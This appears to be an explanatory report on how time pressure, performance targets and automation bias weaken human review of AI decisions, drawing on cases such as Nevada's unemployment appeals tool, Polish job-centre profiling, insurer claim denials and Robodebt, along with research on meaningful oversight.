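# How Time Pressure and Incentives Affect Human Review of AI Outputs

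## What a human reviewer of AI output has to do, and what gets in the way

Human review of AI outputs means having a person check what an AI system recommends, drafts or classifies before the result takes effect. Benefits agencies, health insurers, hospitals, employers and online platforms rely on it, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The reviewer can accept, change or reject the output. Organisations usually adopt AI to handle more cases or handle them sooner, so reviewers tend to work in places that value speed. How well review works as a safeguard depends on whether reviewers can still weigh the evidence in those conditions.

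Nevada's unemployment agency, for example, was preparing in 2026 to have a Google-run AI tool draft decisions on benefit appeals. For each appeal, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony, and issues a written decision within 30 days. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool checks the hearing record and documents against state law and produces a ruling that the referee must sign. Officials said the tool could do this in five minutes, while the old process took 10 minutes to several hours. A spokesperson said the referee's review would take another 10 to 30 minutes.

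The agency's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, had earlier given a much smaller figure. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), Stanfield estimated two minutes for the AI's draft and three to five for the referee's check, and said that a hearing can last up to five hours. A referee can't reread the transcript of a five-hour hearing in five minutes, so at that pace the referee must be checking the draft against memory. Stanfield responded that the referees took part in the hearing and know what to look for. This is a fair point, and it makes Nevada a favourable case, because many reviewers know the claimant only from a file.

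### The steps of a real check

For the Nevada referee, a check that could change the result would run roughly as follows:

1. Read the file itself, including the testimony and the documents, and not only the AI's account of them.
2. Form a view of what the facts and the law support.
3. Compare that view with the AI's ruling and find where they part.
4. Look for what is missing, such as a payslip that nobody submitted or a regulation that the draft leaves out.
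5. Decide whether to accept, change or reject the ruling.
6. Record the reasons, so that the claimant or a court can follow them.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks for much the same. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the ICO expects the reviewer to have the training to understand the system and the authority to change its decision, and to take the relevant data into account for every decision about a person. The organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

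A referee who skips the first two steps and starts from the draft, which is tempting, can miss some errors. In Nevada's own tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and sometimes failed to gather information from all the appeal documents. (The agency's director said that staff had since fixed both faults.) A referee who starts from the draft can still find a wrong citation by looking it up, but nothing in the draft shows that the tool missed a relevant document, so the referee would have to open the file to notice.

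Some employers prevent reviewers from starting with the AI's answer. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. An employee then reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department withholds the risk rating, does not tell the employee that a model made the referral, and mixes in control cases. This works because the model only refers requests for review. Nevada could not hide a drafted ruling from the referee who has to sign it, but it could ask for the referee's own view before showing the draft.

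### Time, incentives and dependence

Three pressures cut the check short. The most obvious is lack of time. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Mary Tate and Haibo Yang, information management researchers in New Zealand, describe office workers who use generative AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then needs hours to correct. They report that the person who produced a draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but that the reviewer now does more than 80%. Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes let problems through. These figures come from practitioners' impressions, not measurement, but the mechanism is easy to believe, since AI speeds up writing without speeding up checking.

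Incentives can discourage careful review even when reviewers have plenty of time. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, gives two examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, performance targets put the volume of debt notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. In Poland, job-centre advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. More time per case would not have solved the Polish problem, because the managers opposed the overrides themselves.

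The remaining pressure is dependence on the AI's output. A reviewer may know the case mainly through the system's summary, or may face technical material they feel unqualified to question. Habit increases this dependence. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator who opposes the appeals tool, told The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." The pressures also reinforce each other. A volume target leaves less time for each case, and a reviewer short of time reads the summary instead of the file.

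### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) uses an older wording, in which the machine serves as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". Agreeing with an AI is not in itself a sign of bias, because a referee who reads the file and reaches the same result as the draft has done the job. A referee who signs without reading has not done the job, even if the draft happens to be right.

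The bias produces two sorts of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the referee overlooks the document that the tool left out. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the referee signs a ruling that rests on the wrong statute. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) induced commission errors by showing Greek teachers a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10 for work that deserved 8, together with a list of which answers were correct. The teachers' own marks were 22% further from the fair mark when the 5 was attributed to an AI instead of a colleague. When the wrong mark was too generous, the attribution made no detectable difference, so people do not defer equally to all AI errors.

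A suspicious reviewer can find commission errors in the output itself. To avoid omission errors, the reviewer has to search beyond the output, which takes longer and often turns up nothing. Sometimes the reviewer never sees the case at all. For example, DWP's model would not normally send staff a fraudulent request that it had rated as low-risk. The department therefore also sends them a random sample of low-risk requests, according to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

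### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to object

A reviewer can let an error through because it looked fine, or because it looked doubtful but not doubtful enough to act on. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, distinguishes these two causes. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying the theory to AI oversight.

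The theory works from two rates. The catch rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects. From these it derives sensitivity, which is how far apart right and wrong outputs look to the reviewer, and the criterion, which is how much sign of trouble the reviewer needs before objecting. In the simplest version

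- sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and
- the criterion is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A higher c means a more reluctant objector.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A suspicious reviewer catches 80% of the errors (40) and wrongly rejects 20% of the correct outputs (190). A reviewer who is reluctant to reject outputs catches half the errors (25) and wrongly rejects 4.6% of the correct outputs (about 44). Both have a d′ of about 1.7, which means they distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones equally well. They differ in how readily they reject an output, which is measured by c and is 0 for the suspicious reviewer and 0.84 for the reluctant one. Training in how to spot errors might help both of them. Telling the reluctant reviewer to be more careful would mostly lead to fewer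 missed errors but more false alarms.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how well someone reviews. The suspicious reviewer gets 80% of the 1,000 cases right and the reluctant one 93%, while someone who accepts everything without reading gets 95%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on AI-assisted decisions, which mostly measures accuracy and agreement with the AI and so doesn't show when a design has shifted people's threshold for evidence.

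A reviewer's ability to detect errors and their threshold for flagging them can change independently. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI models audit recommendations that came with accounts, in varying detail, of how they had been checked. The models caught nearly all the planted errors regardless of the account, but in the most susceptible model the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew longer. Human reviewers may well react differently, but the result shows how a change in presentation can change the threshold without affecting detection.

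Incentives act most directly on the reviewer's criterion for objecting. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a paper on perception, explains that an observer can adjust this criterion to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. If an override takes ten minutes and displeases a manager, while a missed error has no consequences for the reviewer, a sensible reviewer will rarely object. Lack of time and dependence on a summary more plausibly reduce sensitivity, because the reviewer never sees the facts that would distinguish a wrong output from a right one.

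### What an override rate can show

Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, often know how many outputs their reviewers change but seldom know how many needed changing. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, reviewers who override 1% of outputs could be catching every error or none. The table compares three hypothetical reviewers who each override 10 outputs in a set of 1,000 that contains 10 errors.

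| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1% | 100% |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1% | 50% |
| C | 0 | 10 | 1% | 0% |

The override rate equals e × H + (1 − e) × F, where e is the AI's error rate, H is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrides (the catch rate), and F is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overrides. The override and error rates alone don't determine both H and F, but they do limit H, because the catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. Nevada's contract with Google required that state workers judge the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. If the tool were right exactly that often, referees who overrode 1% of rulings could catch at most a tenth of the bad ones. A low override rate is therefore strong evidence of poor review only if there is good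 independent evidence that the AI's error rate is higher than the override rate.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS observes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers were exercising their own judgement. Nobody can tell whether they were without knowing how often VioGén was wrong and which 5% of its recommendations the officers rejected.

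Reviewers' mistakes can be measured by comparing their decisions with the correct answers, but those are often hard to get. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP staff refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years. The department counts a flag as correct when the employee refuses payment, so its figures don't measure the employee's own mistakes. Hiding the risk rating at least keeps the employee from simply copying it. In hiring, there may be no agreed answer, because the employer and the software provider can have different ideas of a fair shortlist. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove that automation bias has occurred. A deployer can learn more by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, and counting how many its reviewers find.

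### 300 outputs a day

A hypothetical reviewer has six hours a day to review 300 AI outputs, or 72 seconds for each. If a full check, from reading the file to recording reasons, takes six minutes, the reviewer can fully check only 60 outputs a day, or one in five.

Now suppose that 5% of the outputs are wrong, which makes 15 errors a day. If the reviewer picks the 60 files at random, the full checks will cover 3 of the 15 errors on average, and the other 12 will pass unread. On about one day in thirty, the 60 files will contain no errors. Even catching 3 assumes that a full check never misses an error. Fully checking every file would take 30 hours, or five reviewers.

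The reviewer could instead spend 72 seconds on every file. This catches more errors than the random full checks if a quick look detects more than 20% of them, which depends on the task. A reviewer may notice a wrong date in a minute but probably won't notice a missing document. Quick looks also produce false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 285 correct outputs, that introduces about 14 errors, nearly as many as the AI made.

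*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that research on human oversight reports mixed results. People draw three different conclusions about review under time pressure. The first is that it is a formality that puts a human signature on the AI's decision and changes little else. The second is that working conditions determine how well review works, so reviewers with enough time, information and authority, and no penalty for disagreeing, will catch errors that hurried reviewers miss. The third is that people should review fewer AI decisions and check each one fully, choosing them by risk, by uncertainty or at random.

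## The view that review under pressure is a formality

People who call human review a formality disagree about why it changes so little. Some think organisations rarely give reviewers enough time or authority to do the job. Others think people judge algorithms badly even when they have both, in which case a lighter workload would not help much.

### What oversight policies assume

Green (2021) takes the harsher view in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned contested American risk assessments of criminal defendants and of families reported to child welfare services. The documents rarely cited evidence that oversight works. When they cited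 research on how people use algorithms, it was usually to warn that people rely on them too much.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are legal or similarly serious. Green considers this protection weak. In courts and child welfare, a person usually makes the final decision already, so the restriction seldom applies, and an agency that is covered can avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. Many of these laws also let people request human review after an automated decision, but that helps only those who know about the right and are able to wait.

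Fourteen documents rely on officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. Green objects that officials use this discretion badly. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do depart from risk assessments, but frequently to detain defendants the tool would release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

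The judges' overrides changed a great many decisions, which counts against the view that review is a formality. They suggest instead that review can do harm. It is hard to prove that a judge was wrong to detain someone, because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. The unequal treatment of defendants with equal scores is better evidence of bad overrides, although judges also see facts that the score leaves out.

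The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but Green identifies three requirements in them: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information. Reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already disagree. Explanations of the algorithm are supposed to help reviewers understand it, but in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. On the third requirement, Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

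The job itself is also difficult. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an impossible task in 1983, and Green agrees. But the argument is stronger for a risk score than for a drafted ruling, because a benefits referee can notice that the software missed a payslip without being better than it at predicting anything.

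Green's second charge is that oversight policies protect bad tools. When someone doubts that an algorithm is accurate or fair enough for a decision, the agency or court responds that a person has the final say. This settles the doubt, so nobody improves or withdraws the algorithm. If the reviewer cannot correct its errors, they continue with less scrutiny than before.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for instance, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless and the court's reasoning doesn't justify using one that does. Austria's employment service similarly praised its profiling algorithm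 as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a "second opinion".

Better review would answer only part of this charge. Green argues that some uses, such as police facial recognition, are unjust however accurate they become, and that a competent reviewer would only make them harder to oppose. This argument is about which systems should exist, so changing reviewers' hours or staffing would not address it.

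The criticism of human ability depends on evidence, and Green treats it as less settled than the conclusion suggests. Green writes that how much better design could improve oversight is "an open empirical question". Green considers cognitive forcing promising and mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

### Quasi-automation

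Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, puts more weight on how organisations set up the job. Wagner uses "quasi-automation" for systems that would be fully automated if a person didn't rubber-stamp the results. An organisation can have a legal reason to build one, because restrictions such as Article 22 apply only to decisions made without human involvement. European data protection authorities have tried to close this gap with guidelines, quoted in the Dutch *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and oversight must be more than a token gesture. As of 2025, "meaningful" had still not been fully defined.

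Wagner looks at self-driving cars, border checks and content moderation. A driver who has to take over from an automated car needs around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too slow for many emergencies. The border agency Frontex says guards at EU borders have 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner argues that guards probably get little more time for an alert from software that screens passenger records, and that they have little freedom to ignore one because the police use the resulting searches to find out whether the software works. The evidence on alerts is weaker than the evidence on driving, because Wagner infers the time from the 12-second average and bases the claim that officers follow every lead on conversations with people who know the field.

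To recognise quasi-automation, Wagner proposes looking for seven signs:

- The reviewer has little time for the task.
- The reviewer has few relevant qualifications.
- The reviewer carries heavy personal liability if the system fails.
- The reviewer gets little support, including psychological support for disturbing work.
- The reviewer has to adapt to the system, when the system should serve the reviewer.
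- The reviewer lacks some of the relevant information.
- The reviewer has no real authority to change the decision, or rarely uses it.

Wagner sets no thresholds, so the list can be used to compare two review jobs but not to determine whether either is adequate. Rare disagreement also does not always mean poor review, because a reviewer of an accurate system should rarely disagree with it. Green likewise objects to guidance that treats frequent overrides as a sign of good oversight, arguing that an agency should repair or stop using a tool that needs so many corrections.

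An employer could change nearly everything on the list. Wagner wants the law to extend the rules for full automation to quasi-automated decisions, hoping employers would then give reviewers more time, training and authority. The proposal makes sense only if these would improve their reviews. Wagner and Green disagree on this point, although people often cite them together.

### Blame for failures outside the reviewer's control

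A reviewer who changes nothing can still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

Elish's fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspaper headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had ignored a recurring fault in the plant's filters, and the designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

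Green describes the same pattern with AI. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, and both the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers for a poor investigation. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that error rate, an officer who treats a match as proof has been careless, but the chief and the suppliers chose to give officers the tool.

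Sometimes the operator deserves more of the blame. Elish opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on a phone and that Uber's design did too little to ensure drivers kept watch. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

These accidents show that a person can be blamed despite having had limited control, but not how often this happens. They leave out the occasions on which an operator noticed a fault and no accident followed. They also concern events after a failure, so they don't establish whether fear of blame makes reviewers more careful beforehand or only more inclined to agree with the machine.

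### Polish job centres

In Poland's profiling of job seekers, an unusually well-documented case, staff could override an algorithm but almost never did. From 2014, job centres scored each unemployed person on 24 pieces of information, some collected at registration and the rest in an interview on a computer. The score placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018) gives the shares as 2% in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that people in the third profile lost access to most employment programmes and could not appeal.

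Clerks could accept or refuse the computer's result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that early statistics indicated they overrode just under 1 in 100, mainly because they had too little time to examine each case. They also worried that a supervisor would hold a change against them if someone challenged it later. The EDPS adds that clerks had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The labour ministry had given the offices conflicting aims. It described the profile as advice and left the final say to staff, but it also wanted decisions to become more uniform across the country, and overrides reduced that uniformity.

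Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the algorithm hesitated to correct it. They trace this reluctance to policy and to how offices were run, and they also discuss management, working conditions and electronic surveillance of staff. They found that clerks also worked around the system without openly correcting it.

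The official override rate of 1% understates how much influence clerks had. During the interview, a clerk had to match the job seeker's answer about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 preset options, and the answers fed into the score. A clerk who chose an option with the desired profile in mind could change the result without overriding it. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff did sometimes adjust profiles to suit what the unemployed person wanted. Anyone auditing the system would have missed some of this influence.

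Practice also varied between offices. In many, the computer effectively decided, while in others the profile was one part of a broader assessment. Since the scoring rules were the same everywhere, the differences must have come from the offices and the people in them. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, identifies four kinds of influence on the clerks' oversight, relating to policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology.

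The Polish government decided to abolish the system by December 2019 after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use. Reviewers did not bring about the abolition. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. The Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. A clerk with plenty of time could have moved a single mother out of that profile, but could not have changed the scoring rules that put her there.

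### Health insurers

The most quoted examples of hurried or constrained review come from two American insurers. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at Cigna that checks whether the tests and procedures on a claim are ones the company accepts for the diagnosis. When they were not, company doctors signed off the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with the 5,000 hours needed to look at each patient's file for one minute.

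Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as simple sorting software that speeds up payment for routine tests, and said the software does not deny anyone care because the check happens after treatment. But a patient can still be left with the bill. The doctors' role is also unclear, since either matching two codes settles a claim and a doctor's signature adds nothing to the decision, or the claim needs more review than a doctor can do in 1.2 seconds.

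In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported on nH Predict, an algorithm that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used to forecast how long older patients would need in rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The main issue was the target managers set for staff, which was to keep actual stays within 1% of the forecast, down from 3%. On a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an employee's average rather than to each patient, the employee had to balance every longer stay with a shorter one. Either way, an employee who thought the algorithm underestimated patients' needs could not consistently act on that belief and still meet the target.

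UnitedHealth responded that the tool is a guide for discussing a patient's needs with families and care providers, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. The company's doctors, not the case managers, made the formal decisions to deny coverage. This defence is weakened because the staff who dealt with the patients had a reason to make their recommendations fit the forecast.

Patients sued both companies in 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. The following month a federal judge in California let part of the case against Cigna go ahead. These early rulings decided whether the claims could be heard, not whether anyone had reviewed the cases properly. The reported figures are good evidence that Cigna's doctors took too little time to weigh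 the medical facts, but they don't show how many denials were wrong.

### Content moderation

Social media companies employ large numbers of people to check posts that users or software have flagged. According to Wagner, Facebook's moderators typically had a few seconds for each item, and low-paid workers in the Philippines dealt with thousands of items a day. Even at 2,000 items in an eight-hour shift without breaks, a moderator would have just over 14 seconds for each. A second algorithm checked the moderators' answers for consistency. Wagner draws on research and press reports from the 2010s, so the figures may not describe the present.

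A few seconds can be enough to review some outputs properly. As the EDPS observes, confirming that a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. A moderator can probably recognise a beheading immediately, but may need to read the rest of the conversation to tell a threat from a joke. If moderators must review every post at the same pace, they have too little time for possible threats, even if they have more than enough for beheadings.

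Moderators also do not choose which posts they review. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that the platform's software decides which posts look suspicious before a moderator sees any. According to Wagner, the queue at Facebook depended on factors including the number and urgency of complaints, press coverage, and whether a complaint came from a police officer or a judge. By anecdotal reports, a post often needed dozens of complaints before a person looked at it. More time per item would not help moderators find harmful posts outside their queue.

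Wagner suspects that Facebook kept people in the process partly to give the impression of human judgement. This is speculation about motives, and it is hard to square with Wagner's other observation that moderators may do work software cannot yet do. The moderators were hurried and narrowly constrained, but they decided whether posts stayed up and the platform depended on their work, so "formality" does not quite describe it.

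### Robodebt

The EDPS account of Australia's Robodebt, in which employees under pressure processed debt notices without proper review, fits only part of the scheme. More fundamentally, according to the Royal Commission's 2023 report, the government had removed much of the human checking that used to come before a debt. From 2016 the government used an online system to ask people to confirm or correct the income that the tax office had on record. If they did not respond, the system could calculate a debt without an employee investigating the case.

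The calculation was often wrong. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, although entitlement to benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing.

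More time would have helped an employee who was free to ask for payslips and cancel the debt, but not one instructed to accept averaged income as proof. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on this kind of averaging had no proper legal basis, and it later repaid or cancelled debts for hundreds of thousands of people. For many of the people affected, no one had reviewed the debt, so Robodebt, although often cited as a failure of human oversight, is better evidence of what happens when an agency removes review and builds a faulty rule into the system.

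### What the cases leave open

These cases were found by journalists, auditors, courts and critics, who look for things that have gone wrong. An office whose reviewers had enough time and caught the errors would be unlikely to attract their attention. The cases are strong evidence that large organisations often ask for review, or claim to have it, without giving reviewers the time or freedom they need. But because none of these organisations consistently provided both, the cases don't show that review fails when reviewers have them.

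Showing that pressure makes review a formality would require comparing reviewers who handle the same cases with the same tool, some in a hurry and others not, or some with permission to disagree and others without. Poland came closest to this by accident, because its offices used one algorithm in different ways. But the accounts of profiling there describe how the offices worked, and do not compare how well the people in each office fared afterwards. Experiments on time limits provide a better test.

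The failures also needed different remedies. At Cigna, doctors needed far more time or far fewer claims to sign. At UnitedHealth, the obvious first step was to drop the target. Polish clerks needed time and managers who would support an override, though even with both they could only have reduced the effects of a discriminatory scoring rule. Robodebt first needed a lawful way to calculate debts, and then reviewers. Calling all of this "rubber-stamping" hides these differences, and an employer who responds by adding a few minutes per case may not fix the actual cause.

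### Proof before adoption

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require a government agency to prove that a person and a system work well together before it adopts the system. The default assumption is that human oversight will be ineffective unless the agency can show otherwise. Green does not want governments to let algorithms decide without human review, or to ban algorithms altogether.

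The agency would first have to justify in writing why the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Some uses, such as predictive policing, might be ruled out however well they work. For the rest, Green asks how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. If a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can largely make the decision, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In the mixed cases, people should keep deciding by themselves unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

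If a person and an algorithm will share the decision, the agency would next have to test how well they decide together. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the practitioners who would do the job. The agency should adopt the system only if the tests suggest that it improves decisions and that people can perform the oversight expected of them. It would then keep monitoring the system, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another.

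The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. This step is harder to apply to private companies because no council votes on how an insurer handles claims or a platform moderates posts. A regulator would have to take on that role.

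A weakness of Green's plan is that it asks for tests with practitioners but does not say that they should work at the speed, and under the targets, that the agency intends to impose. Practitioners who do well in a quiet laboratory may do much worse with 300 cases a day and a supervisor counting them, so an agency could pass the test honestly and still end up with review that is a formality. A realistic trial would have reviewers work at the planned caseload and measure what share of deliberately inserted errors they catch.

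Nevada could run such a trial on its unemployment appeals tool. The agency could give referees a set of past appeals with known correct outcomes, some with the AI's draft and some without, and allow them the 10 to 30 minutes it expects a review to take. It could also score the drafts on their own. If referees with the draft did no better than the draft alone, their review would not be improving the rulings. If they did worse than referees without it, the state would be saving time but giving claimants less accurate rulings.

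## The view that working conditions decide whether review works

People who hold this view accept that reviewers often change very little, but they blame jobs that employers designed badly and could redesign. A Cigna doctor's decisions at 1.2 seconds per claim are a poor guide to how the same doctor would decide with ten minutes, and a Polish clerk might have corrected many more profiles under a manager who welcomed corrections. To be useful, the view needs a description of a good review job and evidence that people who have one catch more errors, but so far the evidence is much weaker than the description.

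### Four conditions for effective review

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight. In their account, a person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it (causal power) and the person knows this (epistemic access), can carry the action out (self-control) and wants to (fitting intentions). A reviewer needs all four, but how much of each is enough depends on the setting, and the paper leaves that question open.

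Causal power means the reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. On a factory floor, this may require a stop button. For software that assesses university applicants, the ability to disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider may be enough. A "pseudo-option" only looks like power, for example when the stop button is broken or the organisation ignores whatever the reviewer does. A real but unattractive option still counts as power. By this test, Polish clerks whose managers forbade overrides had something close to a pseudo-option, while clerks who only feared a reprimand had a real option and a strong reason not to use it.

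Time pressure can also take away a reviewer's power, for example if the reviewer has only a split second to override an output. Something similar could happen more slowly in an office. Suppose Nevada issued every drafted ruling automatically on the thirtieth day unless the referee had objected (it has no such rule). A referee with a backlog would still have the right to object, but could not use it in the cases they had not reached by then.

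Epistemic access means knowing enough to act well: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would achieve. The knowledge need not be perfect. A heavy workload removes it even when no one withholds information. The referee who has five minutes for a ruling is still allowed to open the file, but has time only to read the draft.

Self-control means that the reviewer can choose any of the available actions and follow through, which includes being able to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. A worker who slams the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague, is still in control, so speed alone does not remove self-control. Long shifts are therefore a bigger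 threat to this condition than fast decisions. A quota that people can meet only by skipping breaks is worse still, because it takes away both the time to read and the energy to concentrate.

Incentives most directly undermine the last condition, fitting intentions, which requires the reviewer to want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A hiring manager who must invite the strongest candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking faces a conflict whenever the only correction is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper. People who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but if only overrides require a written report, a reviewer with a doubt that is hard to put into words has a reason to accept the output. An employer could reduce this bias toward acceptance by also asking for reasons in a sample of acceptances.

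Some experimental evidence suggests that intentions matter. The EDPS describes research on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals. Some of them saw recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to limit bias, and the rest saw no recommendations. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implied.

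On this account, a reviewer who has power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective. An employer who takes away any of the first three therefore also takes away the grounds for blaming the reviewer, which is a more exact version of Elish's complaint about crumple zones. The conditions may also affect each other. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The experiment didn't test what participants knew, but reviewers who believe they can't change anything may well stop looking for what is wrong.

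### What reviewers ask for

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people who had just checked an AI model's grading what would make the job better. Six were computer science students and six were psychology researchers, and all had grading experience. Working in groups of three, they received two exercises with 41 student answers each, a sample solution, and the points the model had awarded, and had 20 minutes to check the grading. Afterwards they discussed the experience, and in a second session they built paper mock-ups of an interface that would suit them.

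Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their grades with the AI's. All four groups later judged this inefficient and considered checking only some of the answers, such as those with zero or full points, those of students just below the pass mark, or those that were easy or fun to check. Several people said the work made them feel useless, bored or frustrated. One participant, who set out to find students the AI had wrongly failed, enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group did.

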